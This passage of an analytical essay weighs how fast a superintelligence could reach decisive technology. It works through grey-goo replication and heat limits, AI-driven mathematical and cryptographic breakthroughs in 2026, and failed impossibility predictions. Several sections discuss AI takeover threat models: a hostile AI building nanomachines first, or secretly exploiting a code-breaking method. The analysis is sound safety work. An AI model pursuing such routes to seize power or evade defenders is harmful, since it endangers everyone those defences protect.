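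Freitas began with the smallest machine he thought could copy itself, which had about 70 million atoms, two arms and a simple computer. Since one of Drexler's arms could place about a million molecules per second, he put the minimum copying time at about 100 seconds. Faster arms might reduce that to one second, but they would overheat and make more mistakes, so he thought this was probably unachievable.

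All living things together weigh about 5 trillion tonnes. Their carbon would be enough for about 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines. A population that started with one machine would have to double about 110 times to reach that weight. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three hours.

Freitas then looked for anything that would slow the machines down. If they started in one place, the wind would take about a month to carry them around the world, but they could start in many places. A shortage of sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower, but only for designs people had thought of by then. Heat was the most restrictive limit he found.

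He assumed that the machines would release 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. If the planet is to stay at or below a temperature *T*, the conversion must take at least

*t* = *E* / (*AεσT*<sup>4</sup> − *P*).

Here *E* is the total heat the machines release, *A* is the Earth's surface area and *P* is the solar power that reaches the surface. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, *σ*, relates temperature to radiation, and *ε*, which Freitas set at 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates.

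1. Converting 5 trillion tonnes at 100 million joules per kilogram releases 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules.
2. In this simple model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth's normal temperature is 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin, or 4°C warmer, the planet radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more than it receives from the Sun.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

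Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately. So 20 months is the minimum time for machines whose heat must go undetected. If detection didn't matter and the machines could heat the planet to the boiling point of water, the same formula gives about two weeks. Freitas concluded that in every case he examined, careful monitoring could give enough warning for a defence. He recommended watching the Earth's surface with infrared satellites and banning experiments on artificial, non-biological organisms that could feed themselves.

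### How the ceiling weakened

Yudkowsky and Soares object to Freitas's treatment of airborne machines that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, which he calculated could block out the Sun in about two days. Drexler had assumed that a single hit from radiation would disable a nanomachine. He was looking for a lower limit on what nanomachines could do, so it was cautious to assume something that made them harder to build. Freitas assumed the same, and so gave each airborne machine a thick shield that made up about 99 per cent of its volume. By his own formulas, a machine without the shield could copy itself nearly five times as fast.

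The same assumption that made Drexler's lower bound safer therefore made Freitas's upper bound too low. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Freitas's result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because he combined numbers that were cautious in opposite directions. They suggest that the true minimum time to consume the living world might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost certainly not three years. They give no calculation for these figures.

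Their criticism also applies to the 20-month estimate. The figure of 100 million joules per kilogram also came from Drexler, who had estimated it for machines whose designers made no special effort to save energy. He thought the theoretical minimum might be a thousand times lower, which would reduce the 20 months to 14 hours. Freitas gave both results but considered 14 hours unlikely, because nobody had a design that came close to using so little energy, and living things use hundreds of times more after billions of years of evolution. His heat limit therefore depends mostly on engineering skill. Konopinski and his colleagues avoided this problem in their report on igniting the atmosphere by consistently assuming the worst.

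Other critics replied within weeks of the paper's publication. McCluskey (2000), in *Re*, an email to a discussion list, pointed out that the machines could kill living things without turning all of them into copies. If they converted a tenth of what they destroyed and left the rest for later, they might spread ten times as fast for the same heat. He also doubted that detection was the hardest part of defence. People usually notice wildfires and invasions early, but often can't stop them.

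Finney (2000), in *Re*, an email to another list, considered how much time would be left after the warming became noticeable. Machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would produce enough heat to warm the Earth by 4°C when they had converted only about a millionth of all living matter. By Finney's calculation, they would need only six or seven more doublings, or about 11 minutes, to produce enough heat to boil water all over the planet. (With less rounding, the answer is closer to five doublings.)

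But both men calculated the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, and the air would take much longer than 11 minutes to get that hot. By Freitas's figure for the atmosphere's heat capacity, an extra 10<sup>16</sup> watts would take more than three weeks to warm the air by 4°C. This delay makes Finney's scenario slower, but it also makes average temperature a poor warning sign, because fast-growing machines could multiply many times before it rose. Satellites might detect the machines sooner by looking for hot spots, unless the machines were spread very thinly.

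### The arithmetic of warning

We can calculate the warning time for anything that grows by doubling. If someone notices it when it has reached a fraction *f* of its final size, and it takes a time *d* to double, the time left is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*).

If someone notices the machines when their population is one millionth of its final size, about 20 doublings remain, because 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million. The defenders have about 5.5 hours if each doubling takes 1,000 seconds, as with Drexler's factory, or 20 weeks if each takes a week.

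A detector that is a thousand times more sensitive gives only ten more doublings of warning, which is ten weeks in the slow case but less than three hours in the fast one. Defenders against fast growth therefore gain more from slowing the copying, for example by removing a material the machines need.

Freitas's airborne machines are a good example of fast growth. If people first noticed them at 1 per cent of the number needed to block out the Sun, 3.5 hours would remain before they reached that number. A detector a million times more sensitive would raise this to only about 14 hours. Freitas proposed catching them with a fine net that other nanomachines would carry down through the atmosphere. He estimated that the defenders would need an 88-kilogram package at each of a million sites and that one sweep would take about 24 hours. The sweep would still be under way when the Sun was blocked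 out, but he thought the defenders could catch up because the attackers' growth would slow once they ran short of sunlight.

This defence works only if people have already built it. Freitas also suggested machines that would regularly inspect the cells of plants and animals for intruders. Finney replied that such machines would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone developed them. If a hostile AI were the first to invent nanomachines, defenders would have to rely on older methods.

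Constant doubling is a pessimistic assumption. If a single bacterium and its descendants doubled every 20 minutes without interruption, they would outweigh the Earth within two days. Real bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. Nanomachines would face at least some of these problems, so the formula is better for estimating the least time defenders might have than for predicting the actual time.

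### Possibility and timing

Living cells and Drexler's calculations are good evidence that people could one day build some kind of nanofactory. His critics have found serious practical problems, but no law of nature that forbids it. The case for grey goo is much weaker. Nobody has produced a detailed design for a machine that could feed itself in the wild and outgrow bacteria, so grey goo remains in the third grade of knowledge, things that people can imagine but don't know how to make.

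Even if such machines are possible, people may not build them soon. *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler as saying his method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law". A factory might be able to copy itself in 1,000 seconds and still take a century to invent. In January 2015 Drexler said he didn't expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised project might manage it, and none was built in that time.

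Slow progress since 1992 suggests that the work is hard, but few have tried to do it. Rintamaki reports that the US government's nanotechnology programme spent almost all its money on Smalley's kind of research, and that for many years people derided Drexler's approach as pseudoscience. The slow progress is therefore weak evidence of what a large, well-funded effort could achieve.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to build such machines quickly, though they concede that the first AIs to surpass people might not manage it. Moriarty's experience with diamond is evidence against quick success, because the theorists had worked out how to place the atoms but his team couldn't see the surface well enough to check. A superintelligence might have foreseen this and chosen an easier material, but it would still have needed a laboratory to test its choice and someone to supply the equipment.

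If these difficulties undermine the nanotechnology example, we should also be a little less confident that an AI would find any decisive technology, because people usually support a general claim with the most convincing example they can find. But this would be only modest evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, which doesn't rely on nanotechnology.

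## AI and the believed limits of mathematics and cryptography

Nobody can yet test Drexler's calculations by building his machines. A new algorithm is much easier to test, because it needs no factory, and a computer can often check the proof that it works. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found several algorithms that most experts had thought impossible. They also proved some limits that people had only suspected.

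### The cost of multiplying

Children learn to multiply two numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. If both numbers have *n* digits, this takes *n*² single-digit multiplications, or a million when *n* is 1,000. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Within about a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that did.

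Scientific American uses 12 × 34 as an example. The school method needs four small multiplications, but Karatsuba's needs only three:

1. Multiply the tens digits: 1 × 3 = 3.
2. Multiply the ones digits: 2 × 4 = 8.
3. Add up the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtract the first two results, which leaves 10.

The answer is 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408. A computer can split longer numbers in half, then split the halves, and save a quarter of the multiplications at each split. For numbers with 1,024 digits, this reduces about a million multiplications to 59,049.

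Faster methods use the Fourier transform, which takes a list of samples, such as a sound recording, and works out how strong each frequency is. Computing this directly takes about *n*² operations for *n* samples. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about *n* log *n* operations, where log *n* is the number of times you can halve *n* before you reach 1. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20, so the FFT needs about 20 million operations instead of a trillion. MRI scanners and mobile phones use the FFT, as Maier (2026) notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*.

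*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) shows how the transform helps to multiply 1234 by 5678. Before any carrying, the product contains 32 ones, 52 tens, 61 hundreds and so on. A computer could find these totals by multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other, but for long numbers it is much quicker to transform both lists of digits, multiply the new lists position by position, and transform the result back into the totals. Carrying then gives 7,006,652.

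In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that an algorithm could multiply two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved this half a century later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. By then most experts thought nothing faster was possible.

### Conjectured and proved limits

A working algorithm shows that a task takes no more than a certain number of steps. Proving that the task can't be done in fewer means showing that every possible algorithm needs at least that many, including algorithms nobody has thought of. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, points out that *n* log *n* is a proved limit for sorting, but nobody had proved such a limit for the Fourier transform.

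The proof for sorting is short. A list of *n* items can be in *n*! different orders, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *n*. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> orders. A method that always works therefore needs at least

log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) ≈ *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*

comparisons when *n* is large. Three items, for example, have six possible orders. Two comparisons can distinguish only four, so you sometimes need a third.

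This kind of proof avoids Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, because it doesn't depend on a list of known methods. But it covers only methods that fit its definition. For example, a postal worker who sorts letters by dropping them into numbered pigeonholes never compares one letter with another, so the limit on comparisons doesn't apply.

Mathematicians had proved limits on how fast the Fourier transform can be computed only under severe restrictions. Maier describes a 1973 proof by Jacques Morgenstern that a method needs about *n* log *n* operations if it never multiplies by a constant larger than one. People believed *n* log *n* was a limit for all methods mainly because no one had found a faster one in decades of searching.

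### OpenAI's results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picks out several that matter to theoretical computer scientists like himself, including ways to multiply integers and compute Fourier transforms in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The new cost has the form

*n*(log *n*)<sup>1−*ε*</sup>,

where *ε* is a tiny positive number. Cook gives it as 10<sup>−13</sup> for the Fourier transform. For a million samples, that would save about three operations in every ten trillion. To halve the work, log *n* would have to be 2 to the power of ten trillion.

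For multiplication, *ε* was even smaller, at 2<sup>−182</sup>. The method also builds on Harvey and van der Hoeven's algorithm, which was already useless in practice. Henry (2025) notes that their algorithm gives an advantage only for numbers larger than 2 to the power of 1729<sup>12</sup>, which have more than 10<sup>38</sup> digits.

But David Harvey, one of the two mathematicians whose algorithm the AI had beaten, considered the improvement huge. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) compares it with a celebrated advance of 2007, which saved less than a factor of log log *n*. Any fixed power of log *n*, however small, eventually outgrows log log *n*. He also says the old running time was "widely believed to be optimal", so the AI had done something most experts thought impossible.

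Cook had wondered whether the crack would widen, and it did within seven weeks. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the true cost of the Fourier transform is about

*n*√(log *n*)

in a standard model called a linear circuit. Each step in such a circuit takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies each by any constant and adds the results. Some circuit of about this size works, and no circuit can be much smaller. Morgenstern's limit still holds for the methods it covers, so the new circuits must use constants larger than one.

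For a million samples, √(log *n*) is about 4.5, so Maier estimates that even a perfect version would be at most four or five times as fast as the FFT. A real version might be no faster, because the model ignores the time computers spend moving data and allows constants that may be too large or delicate to use. The new limit also applies only to methods that do nothing more than add up multiples of numbers.

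The AI also showed that people had been too optimistic about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and many computer scientists thought the best possible method would take little more than *n*². Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's proof that the true exponent is 9/4. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, rather than by 4 as people had hoped. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence in an exponent of 2, though he saw no strong argument for it.

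Most of the experts' other beliefs held up better. Harvey says that most results in the October release were at least expected to be true. In November, both Anthropic and OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the 1970s that no reasonably small circuit can calculate a quantity called the permanent, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. So a widely held belief about what is mathematically possible is some evidence even without a proof, but people should not rely on it completely.

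### Checking a proof without understanding it

Harvey studied the multiplication paper hard for two weeks, with an AI to explain it, and understood only a small part. The AI seemed to read and understand the whole paper in a few minutes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on another of the problems OpenAI solved, called part of OpenAI's solution "some alien craziness".

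This resembles Arbital's strongly uncontainable agent, whose plans we could read without seeing why they would work. In mathematics, people can deal with this problem by having a computer check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. They then only have to make sure that it proves the right statement. Maier reports that a blogger rebuilt and rechecked the November proof about Fourier transforms in about four hours on one Apple computer. Nobody has a similar checker for a plan to build a machine or release a microbe, because someone would first have to describe, correctly and completely, how the relevant part of the world works.

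### Security that depends on conjectures

Most encryption relies on tasks that people believe to be hard. It is easy to multiply 83 by 97, but harder to find the two factors of 8,051. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. The security of RSA, a method from 1977 that people still use, depends on there being no such way, as Recht (2026) explains in *Cryptopocalypse*.

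Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. That question was still open in late November 2026. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is secure, because factoring might be one of the easier problems. Other assumptions about hardness have already failed. Vitalik's list of AI discoveries includes a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case.

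The one-time pad, by contrast, is provably secret. The sender shifts each letter of a message by a random amount, using a secret list of shifts that only the receiver shares. A spy who intercepts the letters QXB can find a list that turns them into YES, another that turns them into DUE, and one for every other three-letter word. Since all the lists are equally likely, the spy learns nothing except the length. If *M* is a message and *C* is its coded form,

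*P*(*M* | *C*) = *P*(*M*).

A one-time pad encodes a message using a secret list of random numbers. A superintelligence with only the coded message would do no better than anyone else at reading it, because the original can't be worked out without the list. The proof of this assumes that the list is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages in the 1940s because the Soviets had used the same pages of their pads twice. A spy might also steal the list or bribe a clerk. Most people don't use one-time pads because they would have to deliver a secret list as long as all the messages they wanted to send.

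### What AI found in cryptography

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, one gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. US standards required government agencies to stop signing with keys of this size, about 309 digits, by the end of 2013, so the findings mainly affect people who kept using outdated systems.

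Later that month, Anthropic published an attack on newer codes. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA with an algorithm Peter Shor discovered in 1994. Standards bodies have therefore been moving to codes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is hard, and cryptographers thought it would be hard for quantum computers too. The main US standards use lattices with extra mathematical structure to keep the keys short. Anthropic's AI found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure.

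The number of steps Anthropic's attack needs grows far more slowly than people expected. Suppose one attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and another takes *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>. When *n* is 1,024, the first takes 2<sup>1,024</sup> steps and the second takes 2<sup>100</sup>. If the defenders double *n*, the first rises to 2<sup>2,048</sup>, but the second only to 2<sup>121</sup>. Anthropic's attack grows roughly like the second with one measure of the lattice, but it also grows exponentially with another, the lattice's rank, according to an update by Aaronson quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026).

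For the codes people use, the new attack is much slower than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, several of whom Anthropic had briefed, calls the attack's scale "galactic", but the group expects improvements soon. It recommends continuing to move away from older codes, combining codes that depend on different kinds of mathematics, and designing systems that can replace a broken code quickly.

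Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls questioning the choice of structured lattices in 2022. He didn't know of an attack, but he thought the extra structure made a clever one more likely and that it was worth accepting longer keys to avoid it. This warning about an unknown method was useful because it gave a reason to expect trouble in one particular place and pointed to a safer alternative.

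Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the extra structure. The cryptographers take this as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. It is better evidence than a failed search by people alone, because the same search found something in the structured case. A more capable AI might still find a better attack.

Anthropic held a briefing two weeks before it published its findings, but other discoveries are still secret. Zvi (2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*) reports that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to post-quantum codes. He adds that, as far as he can tell, nobody has "cracked" the systems in use, and that some people think the press exaggerated the danger. Recht, who wrote before the findings became known, dismissed such talk as rumour and argued that useful quantum computers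 may never exist. His argument is a good reason not to panic about attacks that need a quantum computer, but it doesn't apply to attacks that run on ordinary computers.

In this case the companies that made the discoveries wanted to warn people, but a hostile AI would have no reason to. It could also use a practical code-breaking method as soon as it found one, without building a factory first.

### How original AI research is

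The algorithm results coincide with faster progress on open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A fast computer can sometimes refute a claim about all whole numbers, for example, just by trying numbers until one fails. But most of the AI results needed some other kind of argument.

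Other evidence suggests that AI systems still rely heavily on existing ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes searches for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

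The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

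These findings are compatible with the mathematical results. A famous open problem has an exact question and a clear test of success, whereas a researcher at Epoch often has to decide what is worth asking and whether the answer is any good. An AI that is poor at making those judgments could still be dangerous if someone gave it a precise goal. An attack also doesn't have to be original to work. The multiplication algorithm built on one from 2021, and experts who knew the older one well still thought the new one couldn't exist.

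### From mathematics to the laboratory

Mathematics is probably the most favourable field for AI research, because it needs no experiments and an AI can try thousands of ideas and quickly discard the bad ones. It can also be very cheap. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes OpenAI as saying in August that generating the text its model needed to solve or make substantial progress on ten long-standing problems would cost roughly $2,000. That excludes the cost of training the model, but few laboratories could start ten ambitious experiments for that sum.

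AI has made discoveries in laboratory science too, but they have depended on experiments done before or after the AI's work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can predict the shapes of most proteins, was trained on about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over half a century. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested on bacteria, then used it to search about 6,000 others for antibiotics. They tested 99 of its best suggestions, and 51 slowed the bacteria's growth. One of these, halicin, cured infections in mice. The model saved the researchers a great deal of searching, but they still had to test its suggestions to find out which ones worked.

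Testing in people takes much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a lung disease and to design a drug for it, and had selected the drug by early 2021. The results of a trial in 71 patients appeared in 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show how well the drug works, and a faster AI could not have made the patients' lungs respond sooner.

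## Failed predictions and what the cases have in common

Radio and fission are famous because they worked. Someone who studies only such cases will conclude that experts are usually wrong when they call something impossible. We also need to look at discoveries that people expected but that were never made, such as the hafnium bomb, which at first looked very much like fission.

### The hafnium bomb

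Some atomic nuclei, called isomers, can hold extra energy for years. One isomer of the metal hafnium, discovered in the 1970s, holds 2.45 MeV per nucleus and gives it off as gamma rays so slowly that half is left after 31 years. A kilogram stores as much energy as about 300 tonnes of TNT, roughly a sixtieth of what a kilogram of uranium-235 releases by fission. Nobody disputed that the energy was there, but it was unclear whether anyone could release it at will.

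In 1998 Carl Collins and his group at the University of Texas at Dallas thought they had used X-rays to make a hafnium isomer release its stored energy. They pointed a dental X-ray machine at less than a millionth of a gram of the isomer and counted a few per cent more gamma rays than usual at two energies. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) describes what followed. The excess was small enough to be chance, and critics pointed out that the nuclei would have had to absorb X-rays about a million times as readily as theory allowed. JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government, called the experiment "inconclusive, at best".

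A team at Argonne National Laboratory then tried a beam about 100,000 times as intense and found nothing. Collins replied that aluminium in their target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that mattered. The team removed it, tried again in 2002 and still found nothing. Collins reported new successes at a laboratory in Japan, but William Herrmannsfeldt, a physicist who advised the Pentagon on the project, calculated from Collins's own figures that it would take about 16 MeV of X-rays to release each 2.45 MeV, which ruled out a useful power source.

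The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, nevertheless set up a panel in late 2002 to consider how to mass-produce the isomer, and budgeted $30 million for hafnium research over two years. The Pentagon had been interested for several years. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Peter Zimmerman recalls a briefing in 1999, shortly before he became a government arms control adviser. The Pentagon seemed to expect a five-pound hafnium grenade to explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT, but five pounds of the isomer holds only about a third of that energy, or 0.7 kilotons. Officials also suspected that Russia was ahead, because it had a large and expensive site whose purpose they didn't know.

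The State Department put isomer weapons on an export control list. Its officials accepted that such weapons were then impossible, but argued that the world had gone from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima in less than seven years. This is a mere possibility argument, and it would work equally well for any weapon anyone claimed to have thought of. In 2004 DARPA cut the budget by about half, and the House and Senate Armed Services Committees recommended against the funding, as AIP reported. Congress soon stopped the Defense Department from spending money on isomers. The Department of Energy apparently paid for one more test, but nobody had published the results when Zimmerman wrote his account in 2007.

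Before anyone ran careful tests, hafnium and fission both involved a large store of energy that nobody knew how to release, and many experts were doubtful. In 1939 groups in New York and Paris detected neutrons from fission within weeks of looking, but the hafnium signal vanished when independent physicists used better equipment. A chain reaction in hafnium was also much less plausible in theory, because its gamma rays lose most of their energy to electrons before they can trigger anything, while the neutrons from fission can split more nuclei.

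### Polywater, cold fusion and psychic spies

In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin and his colleagues reported a new form of water, which they condensed in very thin quartz tubes. It was thicker than ordinary water and boiled at a higher temperature. Western chemists named it polywater, and one scientist warned that it might turn the oceans into polywater. The samples were ordinary water with impurities, as Deryagin conceded in 1973.

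In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and by the end of the year a panel advising the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence for the claim. Some enthusiasts carried on, and in 1995 the promoters of one device said that one watt of input would produce more than a thousand watts of heat.

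From the 1970s to 1995, the US Army and intelligence agencies spent about $20 million on people who tried to describe distant places by psychic means, partly out of fear that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Reviewers concluded in 1995 that no intelligence operation had relied on the results.

In all these cases the effect was weak or erratic and did not become clearer with better methods. That is a useful warning sign, but it is visible only after people have had time to improve the methods. David Hughes's radio signals of 1879 were real, even though they were also faint and hard to explain.

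### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

Measuring how often forecasts succeed requires scoring a whole list, including the forgotten entries. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had a panel of eight experts rate them, and reported in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) that fewer than half had come true in time.

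In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that about 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were correct. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser considers Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident because they had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts.

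Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar success rate for older American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did little better than anyone else. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a study of non-fiction predictions by three science fiction writers, in which Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent.

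Military forecasters seem to have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020 and asked ten senior army scientists to judge them. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap: about 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communication were right, but less than half of those in other fields were. He suggested that steady trends in cost and performance had made computers easier to predict.

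These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit and counted a system that someone had built and tested, even if no army had adopted it. They also describe a stricter study by Fye and colleagues, which counted a 20-year forecast as right only if the event happened within six years of the predicted date. Only 14 per cent of that study's long-range forecasts passed. Assessments of the same forecaster can differ too. Luu finds that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was 7 per cent accurate, whereas *The track record of futurists seems fine* calls his record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

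A more serious problem for threat models is that all these studies start from existing forecasts. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, so a forecaster could have a perfect score despite missing the most important weapon of the century.

### Clarke's list and Clarke's rule

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke tried to list what forecasters had missed. He made two columns, which Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*. "The Unexpected" includes X-rays, nuclear energy, radio, photography and the ionosphere. "The Expected" lists ideas that people had entertained for centuries, such as flying machines, submarines, death rays, immortality and telepathy.

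By Clarke's own account, people had achieved everything in his "unexpected" column but only some of the "expected" one. This comparison makes unexpected things look more promising than they are, because nobody can list an unexpected thing that never happened. As The Technium points out, Clarke also sorted the items by his own judgement, without searching the records for early predictions. Soddy and Wells had written about atomic energy decades before fission, so only the route to nuclear energy was unexpected. X-rays fit the column better, since hardly anyone had imagined photographing the bones in a living hand.

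According to Clarke's first law, in the version that Fabius Maximus reprints, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is "very probably wrong". Clarke had good examples of the second kind. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never know what the stars are made of, and within a few decades astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours. In 1956 Britain's new Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge", a year before the first satellite was launched.

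But Clarke chose these examples because the experts were wrong. He left out the many scientists who have correctly called perpetual motion impossible. Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general bias against change. Deryagin and Fleischmann are also exceptions to the first half of the rule, since both were distinguished scientists in their sixties who were wrong about what was possible.

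Clarke's explanation of the mistakes is more helpful than the rule. He distinguishes failures of nerve, in which experts have the facts they need but won't accept the conclusion those facts support, from failures of imagination, in which a vital fact is still undiscovered. A colleague who checks the reasoning can correct a failure of nerve but not a failure of imagination, which is Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives.

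### Comparing the cases

| Case | Function foreseen? | Route foreseen? | Limit invoked | Did it hold? | Years from key discovery to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio across the Atlantic | Yes | No | The horizon | No | 19, to commercial service |
| Radio death ray | Yes | Yes | Transmitter power | Yes | Never used |
| Fission bomb | Yes | In part | Reactions used more energy than they released | No | Under 7 |
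| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Heat lost as radiation | Yes | Never happened |
| Castle Bravo's extra power | No | No | Highest predicted yield, 8 megatons | No | 0: the test revealed it |
| Cheap gene editing | Yes | No | Difficulty of designing proteins | No | Under 1 in human cells, 11 to a treatment |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | In outline | None that rules them out | – | Not made |
| Nanofactories | Yes | In outline | Too few reliable reactions | Unknown | Not made |
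| Faster Fourier transform | Yes | No | *n* log *n* steps | No | No practical use yet |
| Hafnium bomb | Yes | Claimed | Nuclei absorb too few X-rays | Yes | Never used |
| Cold fusion | Yes | Claimed | Nuclei repel one another | Yes | Never used |

In every case except Castle Bravo, people had imagined the function beforehand. This is partly a selection effect. People can't argue about whether something is possible until someone has thought of it, so famous arguments about possibility are mostly about things people had foreseen. Some discoveries, such as X-rays, were made without any such argument.

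People foresaw routes much less often. Nobody had the whole route to radio, fission, cheap gene editing or the faster Fourier transform before the discovery, and each surprised most experts. People did propose definite routes to the death ray, the burning atmosphere, the hafnium bomb and cold fusion, but none of them worked. Other specific proposals succeeded, so being specific is not a bad sign in itself. Rocket pioneers described how to reach space decades before anyone did, and Austin Burt described gene drives ten years before CRISPR made them practical.

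Most of the limits that failed applied to the methods people knew. The limits on the death ray and the burning atmosphere held because they were based on energy that the process had to supply or would lose. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, the objections to hafnium and cold fusion concerned particular mechanisms, yet they have held so far. A gap in an impossibility argument therefore does not mean that anyone will find a method that works.

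A roughly correct energy calculation can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In 1926 a professor named Bickerton calculated that a gram of anything needs about 15,000 calories to escape from the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that a rocket to the Moon was basically impossible. His figures were about right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground, and only the small part of the rocket that is left has to escape.

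The delays in the last column vary too much to fit a simple rule. Biologists could use CRISPR in human cells within months because they already had the cells and the equipment, while the fission bomb needed new factories. Money and urgency also mattered. Clarke thought that without the war, people might have taken "the better part of a century" to harness fission.

### How much of the delay was thought

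Building the factories for the fission bomb took longer than understanding the physics. Los Alamos had a workforce of a couple of thousand people at most, according to the blog Nuclear Secrecy (2013), a tiny share of the project's total. People who expect a superintelligence to produce a decisive weapon quickly usually assume the opposite, that thinking takes up most of the lead time.

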